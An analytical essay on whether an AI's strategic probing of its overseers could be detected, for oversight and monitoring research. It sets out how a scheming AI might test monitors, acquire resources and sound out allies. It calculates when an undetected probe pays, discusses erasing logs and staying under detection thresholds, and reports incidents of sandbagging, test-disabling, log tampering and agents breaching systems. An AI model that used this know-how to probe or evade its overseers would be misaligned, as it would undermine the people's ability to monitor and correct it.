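# Could an AI's strategic probing be detected, and could it be disguised?

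## What strategic probing is and why an AI might need it

Strategic probing means doing something to find out how others will react, with a later plan in mind. A burglar who rings the doorbell to learn whether anyone is home is probing, and so is a government that sends a patrol towards a disputed border to see how fast the other side responds. An AI that sought power against its developers' wishes would not know how closely people watched it, how much money or computing power it could get, or who would help it. It could work out some of this by reading and reasoning, but it might have to probe for the rest, and probing can leave evidence. So it matters whether the people in charge could recognise a probe, and whether the AI could disguise it as something innocent.

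### Agents, logs and monitors

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (a system that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and the agent may read files, send email, spend money or hand part of the work to other agents.

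Most steps add a line to a log, the running record of what a computer system did and when. A log is one kind of trace, which is any record or lasting effect from which somebody could later infer an act. Logs are far too long for people to read in full, so developers add monitors, which are automated systems that read an agent's actions or reasoning and raise alarms. A monitor may be a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the agent opens a file of passwords, or a second language model instructed to look for misconduct. The overseer is the whole group of people and systems responsible for watching the AI and able to correct or stop it.

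Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought as well as the actions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which the chain of thought revealed a plan that the answers did not. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 was answering biology questions, and the documents it was given stated that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its chain of thought, the model planned to submit some wrong answers to stay under the 50% threshold. It then wrote that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct answers.

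### What counts as a probe

A probe is an act an agent performs at least partly to learn how overseers, markets or other agents respond, for use in a later plan. Computer security uses the word more narrowly. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *probe* as a technique that tries to access a system to learn something about it. That definition covers a network scan but not an email that tests whether an employee would bend a rule, even though an AI seeking power would need to know about employees as much as about networks.

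Passive observation falls outside the definition because it provokes no response. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* similarly defines a passive attack on a computer system as one that tries to learn from the system without trying to alter it, its data or its operations. An AI learns about its overseers passively when it reads its developer's published security policy, or when it guesses from the wording of a question that it is being tested, as Claude 3.7 did. The distinction can be unclear. Opening a document may create a log entry, and an agent that opens the document to find out whether anyone will object is probing.

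Ordinary debugging isn't strategic probing, even though it also provokes responses. An agent changes a setting, sees what breaks and changes it back, but it does this to learn about the code and complete its assigned task. A single command can serve both that task and a hidden plan, which is why the definition includes the words "at least partly" and why experiments made of ordinary work are so hard for an overseer to deal with.

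Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Kovařík and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings to pretend to grasp an object, and OpenAI's model o3, which "solved" a difficult programming task by disabling the tests. In both cases the benefit is immediate and doesn't depend on a later plan. An agent would be both reward hacking and probing if it disabled an unimportant test to find out whether anybody checked, with the aim of disabling more important tests later.

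An agent can rehearse a plan by practicing it on a private copy of a system, where it learns how well it can perform the steps but nobody is there to respond. If it practiced on the live system instead, it would also learn how the overseers react, so the rehearsal would also be a probe.

None of this requires an AI to be conscious or to have desires in the human sense. Kovařík and colleagues require only that the system behave as if it reasoned strategically, and one of their examples shows how little reasoning that can take. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to keep replication rates low, so they measured the rate during particular episodes. The population evolved to replicate fast at all other times. No organism was probing, since none acted in order to learn anything, but selection still produced a population that exploited the gap in the checks. Training could produce an AI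 that does the same, without leaving any probes in the logs for a developer to find.

The things that a power-seeking AI would have to find out suggest three kinds of probe:

- **Testing oversight.** The agent breaks a minor rule, or does something slightly unusual, and waits to see whether an alarm, a question or a new restriction follows.
- **Acquiring resources.** It asks for a bigger computing budget or opens an account, and learns what it can get before somebody wants a reason. The acquisition is useful in itself. It is a probe so far as the agent also learns from the attempt.
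- **Sounding out allies.** It puts a hypothetical question or a small improper request to a person or another AI, and judges from the reply how far that party would go.

### The treacherous turn and scheming

The best-known version of the underlying worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes an imagined scenario in which automated cars and weapons have fewer accidents as they get smarter over several decades, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, finds it cooperative and releases it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and pursues its real goals.

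*Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter on cognitive powers in Bostrom's book, sets out the longer scenario. Researchers build an initial system that helps to improve itself, then the system takes over that work and becomes very capable. In the next phase, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it has to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly. Bostrom thinks such an AI would use abilities such as hacking, to steal hardware and money, and social manipulation, to win support and get free of its keepers. All three kinds of probe would be useful in the covert phase.

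In Bostrom's story, the AI turns against its overseers once it judges that it is strong enough to beat them. By the covert phase, its abilities exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so it could misjudge its opponents badly and still win. A system closer to human level would have no such margin, so it has the most reason to probe. Not every treacherous turn requires probing, though. In one of Bostrom's variants, the AI malfunctions on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers draw a false lesson and trust its successor more. The AI is trying to change what people believe and does not need to learn anything. In another, the AI's goal is to please its sponsor, and it simply discovers a new and horrible way to do so.

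*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers systems closer to human level. Carlsmith uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training (the process that adjusts a model according to how well it does) in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such an AI must understand its own situation, have goals that extend beyond the current task, and believe that behaving well now will bring power later. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that training a goal-directed model somewhat above human level with 2023 methods would produce a schemer, though he admits that the number comes from his gut. He contrasts the schemer with an AI that cares only about its score on the current task. That AI might cheat badly, but it has no use for information that would help only after the task ends, so it would have little reason to probe in service of a long-term plan.

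Unlike an honest system, a schemer must keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It must judge this correctly even though people may be offering it fake opportunities, which Carlsmith calls traps. He compares its position to that of someone planning a theft or a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to tempt people into crime and control much of what they can read. Carlsmith recommends that developers build the best traps they can, partly because even a trap that catches nothing forces a schemer to spend more effort on checking.

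Carlsmith also reports the opposite view, that a sophisticated model would easily tell good opportunities from bad ones, but he finds this less plausible for systems only slightly above human level. How much an AI needs to probe depends largely on which view is right. He describes checking mainly as extra reasoning that takes up a model's attention, so the claim that it would also involve experiments needs a separate argument.

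### Why reasoning might not be enough

In chess and Go, the rules never change, the board shows the full state of the game, and a program can learn by playing against itself millions of times for the cost of the electricity. A conspirator has none of these advantages in politics or conflict. No perfect simulator of a security team exists, since the team's response to an odd payment may depend on who is on shift and how many false alarms came in that week. There are also few recorded episodes to learn from. Wars and coups differ too much from one another to make a good sample, and there is almost no record of AIs trying to gain power. The rules can also change, because people who notice that somebody is exploiting a rule tend to rewrite it.

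A language model has read a great deal about how people behave, and it may predict a typical manager or security team rather well. This reduces an AI's need for real trials but doesn't remove it, because the facts it would most need are local, such as whether anyone reads a particular log, when a particular monitor raises an alarm, and whether a particular engineer would keep a secret. No published text contains those facts, and what the overseers let the AI read may be part of a trap. A small version of this problem already exists for malicious software. Kovařík and colleagues describe how antivirus companies set up honeypots, which are decoy machines that look like real targets. Viruses try to detect the decoys, the companies respond with better ones, and the result is an arms race.

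*Superintelligence 8* quotes a broader objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis meant this to be reassuring, but if he is right, an AI could outthink its overseers and still not know enough to beat them, so it would depend even more on experiments.

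The AI could also wait. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a system with no natural lifespan can stay restrained and covert for longer than people usually plan ahead. Such a system could learn a great deal by passive observation. Carlsmith would reply that waiting is risky for the AI because it gives people time to get AI systems under better control, and a schemer that keeps pretending to be aligned may be helping them do so. A model that is about to be replaced has even less time, unless it can count on a successor with similar goals, a possibility Bostrom raises. Patience probably reduces the number of probes, but it would remove the need for them only if the AI could answer the questions that matter by observation alone.

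### What a probe is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the expected result of the choice that follows. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which this value is very high. A company runs an AI on 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it never misbehaves. An AI that misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. If it could tell tests from real use, it would pass every time and could misbehave after deployment.

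Suppose an agent is considering a forbidden act through a channel that overseers watch with probability 0.5. Acting yields +100 if nobody is watching and −100 if somebody is, while doing nothing yields 0. Without more information, acting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. Now suppose the agent can first use a probe that always reveals whether anyone is watching and that nobody notices. Half the time the channel is unwatched, so the agent acts and gets 100. Otherwise it does nothing and gets 0. The agent's expected value rises from 0 to 50, so the probe is worth 50.

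Next, let the overseers catch the probe with probability *d*, and let a catch cost 100 and end the plan. The probe is then worth

(1 − *d*) × 50 − *d* × 100 = 50 − 150*d*,

which is positive only when *d* is below one third. Other starting beliefs leave much less room:

| Chance that overseers watch the channel | Expected value of the best choice without a probe | Worth of a perfect, unnoticed probe | The probe pays only if *d* is below |
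|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 9.1% |

An agent that is already fairly sure whether its overseers are watching gains little from probing. It has the most reason to probe when the chance that they are watching is about even.

The formula assumes that the probe is equally likely to be caught whether or not anyone watches the channel itself, because another monitor or a later audit may notice it. If only the channel's own monitor could notice the probe, getting caught would never spoil a plan that would have worked. The probe would then be worth 50 − 100*d*, with *d* at most one half, so its average value would never be negative. In this example, probing can lose value on average because a second layer of monitoring works independently of the first.

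Real probes are also unreliable. If a probe is right three times in four, its worth drops from 50 to 25 even when nobody can catch it, and the limit on *d* drops from one third to one fifth. Overseers can reduce the reliability further. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes silent monitoring, in which the monitor reports its findings to people through a separate channel and returns nothing to the agent. An agent that breaks a small rule and hears nothing back cannot tell whether it was seen. If silence is equally likely either way, the probe is worth nothing. The evaluators may also let an agent that has escaped an inner sandbox continue inside a larger controlled environment, to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. However, the agent may still recognise the monitoring, and a shutdown would clearly show that it had been detected.

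The penalty for being caught probing is the most doubtful number in the example. Setting it at 100 assumes that being caught is no worse than acting on a watched channel. Carlsmith thinks that people who caught a schemer could study how it came about and use it as a warning to others, which would damage the prospects of other schemers too. If the penalty is 1,000, the probe is worthwhile only if *d* is below about 4.8%. Carlsmith concludes that schemers might not misbehave until they were extremely confident of getting away with it, and that roughly human-level systems might struggle to become that confident while people were setting traps for them. A probe is one way to gain that confidence, but many probes are already misbehaviour, and the AI would have to risk the first one without it.

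## The traces that each kind of probe leaves

The risk that first probe poses to the AI depends partly on who ends up with evidence of it. An agent may be able to edit a log on the machine where it works, but it can't edit a bank's record of a payment without breaking into the bank's systems. The table below sorts traces by where they are kept. The retention times are rough because each holder sets its own policy.

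| Where the trace is | How long it lasts | Whether the AI could reach it | Who reads it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own action logs and reasoning text | Days to years | Often, if the log is on the machine where the agent works | Monitors read some of it, and people read very little |
| Infrastructure that many agents and employees share, such as a permission server | Weeks to years | Only with administrator access | Security staff, mostly after an alert |
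| Outside parties such as banks, hosting companies and websites | Weeks for many website logs, years for payments | Only by breaking in or getting the company to delete it | The outside party's own fraud and security teams, if anyone |
| The memory of people the AI approached | Years, though details fade | It can mislead them but can't delete what they remember | Nobody but the person who remembers |
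| Lasting changes in the world, such as a new account or a new rule | Until somebody reverses them | Often, but reversing a change leaves another trace | Whoever next uses or checks the thing that changed |

### Inside the developer's systems

The agent's own log usually has the most detail. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), it can include the instructions the agent received, its chain of thought, the commands it issued, the results they returned, and the time of each step. The chain of thought may state why the agent did something, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan warn in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that it doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the action.

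This log is also the easiest for the agent to reach. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Ordinary operating systems protect their logs better. On Linux, for example, an administrator can mark a file so that programs can add lines but can't change old ones. The paper recommends similar protection for agents, or tamper-evident storage, which reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. The record that *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes for each change to a program can reveal tampering because it links to the agent's session logs and includes a digest of each, a short code calculated from the log's contents. If somebody alters the log later, the code no longer matches. The digest has to be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could replace it with a new one.

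An agent that deletes its traces may make itself easier to detect. Security staff can easily overlook one odd command among thousands, but a missing hour in a log that should have no gaps gives them a reason to investigate. Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs while cheating on a security test, in the events around the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

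Shared infrastructure is harder for an agent to alter, because another team usually runs it and the agent has no administrator rights, but its logs contain less. A permission server may record that a request for a file was refused, but not why the agent made it. If many agents share a login, as OpenAI reports many of its research agents did before July 2026, the login doesn't show which of them acted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems in reconstructing an event from several machines. The clocks may disagree, and a log may record the position of a click on a web page but not that the click was on "approve".

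### A forbidden request, a new account and a message

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's sales database asks for a payroll file that its instructions forbid it to open. It expects a refusal, and makes the request to learn whether anybody will follow up. The agent's log contains the request, the refusal and perhaps some reasoning. The permission server records the request separately, with the account name and the time. If an alert goes off, it will also produce a ticket (a record of a problem for staff to deal with), and the engineer who closes the ticket may remember it. The request doesn't reach a bank or a website, and it changes nothing beyond these traces unless somebody tightens a rule.

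All the evidence is therefore in systems that the company controls. It can collect the evidence easily, but no outsider has a copy. Someone may also read the evidence and not act on it. For example, in June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to a test of its agents, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

Now suppose the agent opens an account with a cloud hosting company and pays $20 with a company card to see whether anyone questions the charge. Its own log will show the sign-up pages and what it typed into them. The network of the agent's company may record the connection, and a confirmation email will arrive in some inbox. The host will have the account name, the email address and the network address the agent connected from, and both the host and the bank will have a record of the payment. The account itself is a lasting change. Closing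 it would add another entry to the host's records, and a refund would add a second line to the card statement without removing the original charge.

People who aren't looking for AI misconduct will probably read that statement. Accountants match card payments to receipts, often every month, and ask about any payment without one. The agent is testing whether they will ask, so it can't find out without giving them a chance to catch it.

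Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record how an agent got access to each tool, including whether it created its own account. They also note that a log made of browser snapshots may not show whether the agent agreed to a data policy in an earlier session. The website's record could then be more complete than the developer's.

Finally, suppose the agent sends a contractor a chat message asking whether, hypothetically, he would run a script without filing the usual paperwork if it saved everyone time. The agent's log and the company's chat server both record the message. The contractor's phone may have shown a notification, and he may have taken a screenshot. If he replies, there are two messages to find. Even if the agent manages to delete the conversation, he could still remember it and report it months later. However, he may not find a polite hypothetical question suspicious,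 and nobody else can search his memory for it.

If the possible ally were another AI, its log and stored memory would take the place of the contractor's recollection. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording the messages between agents and every time an agent reads or writes its memory. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the memory systems agents now use may not support an investigation well enough. If the two agents belong to different organisations, each organisation may also hold only some of the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records consistent to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents.

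### Why independent records are harder to remove

A probe needs a response from something other than the AI. The contractor can't answer a message he hasn't received, and the bank can't approve a payment without processing it. So the probe has to affect a system that belongs to somebody else, usually by adding an entry to a log. The system's owner decides who can alter the entry and when to delete it. To remove the entry, the AI would have to break in or persuade somebody to help, and either attempt could leave new traces.

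Several copies of a log help much more if they are independent. If an agent has a 50% chance of erasing each of three copies, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, it will erase all three only one time in eight. If one administrator password opens all three, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting it, it will erase them all half the time. A backup of the agent's log on the same server therefore adds little protection, while a copy on a computer that the agent's account can't write to adds a lot.

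Investigators can also compare independent records. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion partly because credentials (passwords and access keys) it found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken.

A developer may still control records that its AI can't reach. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in the same case using transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The early sets were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller one in mid-August. Investigators who can also get records from outside parties rely less on what the developer chooses to release.

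An outside record is no use, however, if nobody reads it. Hugging Face's automated checks flagged the July intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the Australian government's systems failed to detect a breach on 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site had refused the agent some information and the agent found a way around the blocks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister's promise to investigate why the breach went undetected.

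According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI spotted the activity in August while reviewing its models' conduct and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agent was apparently trying to answer its question, not to test the website's defences, but a deliberate probe could have gone unnoticed in the same way. The developer's own records exposed the breach, even though an agent could generally alter those more easily than a government's.

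A probe can also succeed by drawing no reaction, which would be the most useful result for the agent that asked for the payroll file. Its request would still have to reach the permission server, because a request that never arrived couldn't have set off an alarm. But with no alert, no ticket and no engineer who remembered it, the only trace would be a routine-looking refusal in a log. Somebody might find it in a later audit if the company still had the log.

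Some probes might leave no record outside the agent's own log. An agent could write a suspicious sentence in its chain of thought to see whether the monitor ends the session. If the monitor stores only what it flags, and it doesn't flag this sentence, the agent's log contains the only trace. The developer could fix this by having the monitor store everything it reads. An agent could also watch how the overseers treat another agent that breaks a rule. This passive observation would leave no trace of a probe, but the agent would have to wait for a suitable case.

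### What developers record and how long they keep it

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents store complete activity logs by default. These would include every input and output of the model and its surrounding software, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. Developers would also record changes to the system and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. Public incident reports could leave out private details, while investigators could ask for the full logs. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can make purchases, as the agent with the company card can, or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

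Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, add the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step, and a record of whose identity and permissions the agent used for each action. Some of the context may exist only briefly, so investigators can't recover it unless somebody stored it at the time. The researchers focus mainly on attackers who hijack an agent, but they think a similar description could serve for incidents that an agent causes by itself.

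Current rules and company policies require much less. In the table below, the company policies are those Ezell and colleagues found in 2025, and the AI Act's period comes from Pustozerova and colleagues. The last two rows come from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Rule or policy | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
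| Anthropic's default policy | Inputs and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic's policy after it detects a breach of its usage rules | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Zero-retention agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved customers | Nothing by default | – |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least 6 months |
| EU code of practice, on serious incidents | Information about the incident and its causes | At least 5 years |
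| EU code of practice, on models | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |

The records with the longest retention periods contain the least about what an agent did. A company must keep a description of a model's architecture for ten years, but the conversation in which the model made an improper request may be deleted within a month. The five-year period is for information about serious incidents, so it helps only if somebody has recognised one. The AI Act's duty to report incidents also depends on harm, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that a security breach alone doesn't trigger it. A careful probe would cause no harm, so neither rule would normally cover it.

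The AI Act's logging duty isn't in force yet either, because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) interprets the duty as requiring enough detail to reconstruct how a system functioned. But the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation to other agents, and *Agentic process evidence* found no format for an agent session in the laws and standards it examined. One of those standards, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, comes fairly close. It calls for logs of security-critical actions that include the approver, time, parameters and outcome of each.

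These rules may also miss a developer's internal tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the unreleased model that carried out most of that intrusion. OpenAI had monitored reasoning text mainly in coding work, and less in research. It has since expanded this monitoring and aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Neither goal is a legal requirement.

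According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission argues for tracking information continuously because early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost by the time a company becomes aware of it. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months of logs may not be enough if an attacker has corrupted an agent gradually. An AI that spread its probes evenly over a year would cause the same problem, because a six-month log would never contain more than about half of them.

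Keeping everything for longer would put users' privacy at greater risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company replaces names with codes or combines many people's records. Some customers will therefore still insist on zero retention. If such a customer keeps no logs of its own, a card statement or a hosting company's account record may be the only surviving trace of a probe.

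## From a trace to a finding: base rates and accumulating evidence

A log entry or a card statement shows only that something happened. Before an overseer can say that an AI probed its defences, four things have to go right:

1. Some system or person records the act.
2. A monitor or a person flags the record as worth a closer look.
3. Somebody interprets the act as a probe.
4. Investigators attribute the probe to a particular system and a purpose.

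Suppose the refused request for the payroll file sets off an alert. The engineer on duty might decide that the agent was testing the company's response, or that it was looking for a sales figure in the wrong place. Even if she suspects a probe, she has to find out whether the model had a plan of its own, an outsider had hijacked the agent, or the company's security team was running an exercise.

A probe goes undetected if any one stage fails. If each of the four stages works 90% of the time, the overseer detects about 66% of probes. Interpretation and attribution are probably harder than recording, and if the four chances are instead 95%, 90%, 50% and 60%, the overseer detects only 26%. An AI that probed repeatedly would still run a serious risk, because with ten probes and an independent 26% chance of detecting each, the overseer has a 95% chance of detecting at least one. But the failures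 may not be independent, since a company that doesn't keep the relevant log would miss all ten.

An overseer can act before the last stage, for example by suspending an agent's account as soon as an alarm goes off. But the overseer needs the later stages to decide whether the model itself is untrustworthy. Without that decision, it may give the same model a new account the next day.

AI companies have recently had trouble at several of these stages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure at the flagging stage. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters' blocking and the logging of what they flagged in about 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody had a list of the ones worth reading. These filters looked for people misusing the model, but a wrong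 setting could disable a monitor for probes in the same way.

Monitors can read a model's reasoning and still misinterpret what the model did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its chain of thought that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later ran new chain-of-thought monitors on the record of this incident. They missed it because the model's reasoning led them to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

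Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and could reconstruct what the intruder did, but on 16 July 2026 they still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can flag an act because it matches a known pattern of misconduct or because it departs from the baseline, the distribution of ordinary behaviour. Either way, it will flag some innocent acts. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent acts or sessions that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all acts or sessions that are probes. If the base rate is very low, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

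Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions contain a probe. A monitor that catches 90% of the probes and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions would raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

The alarm is nevertheless strong evidence. It is 900 times as probable if the act was a probe as it is if the act was innocent (0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900). This number is called the likelihood ratio. Before the alarm, the odds that a given session contained a probe were about 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by 900 gives odds of about 900 to 1,000,000, so a probe is still very unlikely.

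A better detection rate would hardly help. A monitor that caught every probe would add one true alarm a day to the same 10,000 false ones. The false alarm rate matters far more:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 47% |

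Axelsson made this calculation for a small office network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. His base rate of 2 in 100,000 was twenty times the one in the example above.

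Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

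### Alarms from monitors of AI agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor that checks commands and other risky actions before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, carries them out. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' work. A slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

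In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% per action is high for a long session. If an agent takes 200 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent is refused and tries another way. If a person had to investigate each one as a possible probe, the monitor would be unusable.

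Developers therefore put further filters between the monitor and the people who review its alarms. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second stage in Anthropic's internal monitoring removes false alarms and sends researchers about 50 trajectories (full sequences of an agent's steps in a task) a week. If the company in the example above picked 50 of its alarms a week at random, its staff would see a real probe about once every 22 weeks. A filter that ranks alarms well would do much better, but staff would never see the probes it ranked too low.

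Anthropic has also tested how well people handle repeated approval requests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in which the agent kept asking for permission to run commands. At some point in each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people might take more care with their own files than in a test environment. The decline among testers is still what one would expect from Axelsson's argument.

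None of these figures measures how often a monitor would catch a probe. Anthropic's tests used actions that were dangerous in themselves, but a probe can be harmless, such as a request for a payroll file that the server is certain to refuse.

### Adding up weak evidence

One refused request is weak evidence that an agent is probing strategically, but a long series of them may be strong evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential hypothesis testing, a method for deciding when such evidence is sufficient. After each observation, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. If the product reaches an upper threshold, the tester concludes that the agent is probing, and if it falls to a lower threshold, that it is not. Between the two, the tester waits for the next observation.

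*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used this method to detect port scans, in which an attacker tries to connect to many addresses on a network to find machines worth attacking. Attackers don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that an attacker's attempts fail 80% of the time and an innocent visitor's 20%. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and a success 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼, so one success cancels one failure.

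The test was meant to catch at least 99% of scanners and wrongly accuse at most 1% of innocent visitors. Wald's formula then sets the upper threshold at 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 and the lower one at 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, so four failures in a row take it to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which passes the upper threshold. Some of a scanner's attempts succeed by luck, so on average the test needs about 5.4 attempts to identify one.

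On one day's traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the method caught every scanner that the laboratory's existing system had flagged. It needed about 4 attempts on average, compared with about 21 for the existing system. It also wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 innocent visitors. Most of the 33 were web crawlers, which collect pages for search engines, and proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. A coding agent that tries one fix after another would be prone to the same false flags, because its ordinary work includes many failures.

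A false alarm rate of 33 in 2,811 is 1.2%, twelve times that of the monitor in the example above. Yet 99.8% of the alarms were correct, because hostile or suspect visitors outnumbered innocent ones by five to one among the visitors tested. The researchers admit that their argument was nearly circular, because they had classified some of these visitors by the share of their attempts that failed. The high base rate explains much of the method's success, and an overseer of AI agents probably wouldn't have it. If one session in a million contains a probe, four failures in a row raise the odds only to 256 in a million. It would take ten in a row to make a probe about as likely as not.

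The evidence from an agent's requests would also be weaker. If systems refuse 5% of an innocent agent's requests and 10% of a probing agent's, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and each granted request slightly lowers the total. With the same thresholds, the test would need an average of about 220 requests to expose the probing agent. An agent that probed rarely enough could stay within the ordinary variation in refusals, although it would also learn more slowly.

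To add up evidence, a monitor has to look at more than one action at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI built such a monitor. The company had paused internal use of a model that could work for very long periods, after incidents in which each step could look acceptable but the whole sequence was not. The monitor it then built reads the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session until the user has checked it. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. OpenAI doesn't report how many alarms the monitor raised, but says it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

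When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It then logged into its user's other machines and tried, without success, to log into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. Nothing suggests that the model was gathering information for a later plan, but a probe could look just the same. A developer that grades incidents by the harm they cause will tend to rate probes as low severity.

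### When the evidence is spread over many copies

Jung and colleagues tracked each internet address separately. If four addresses each make one failed attempt, each has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the test flags none of them. They left such distributed scans out of their study, but suggested that it might be possible to combine "low grade" signals afterwards.

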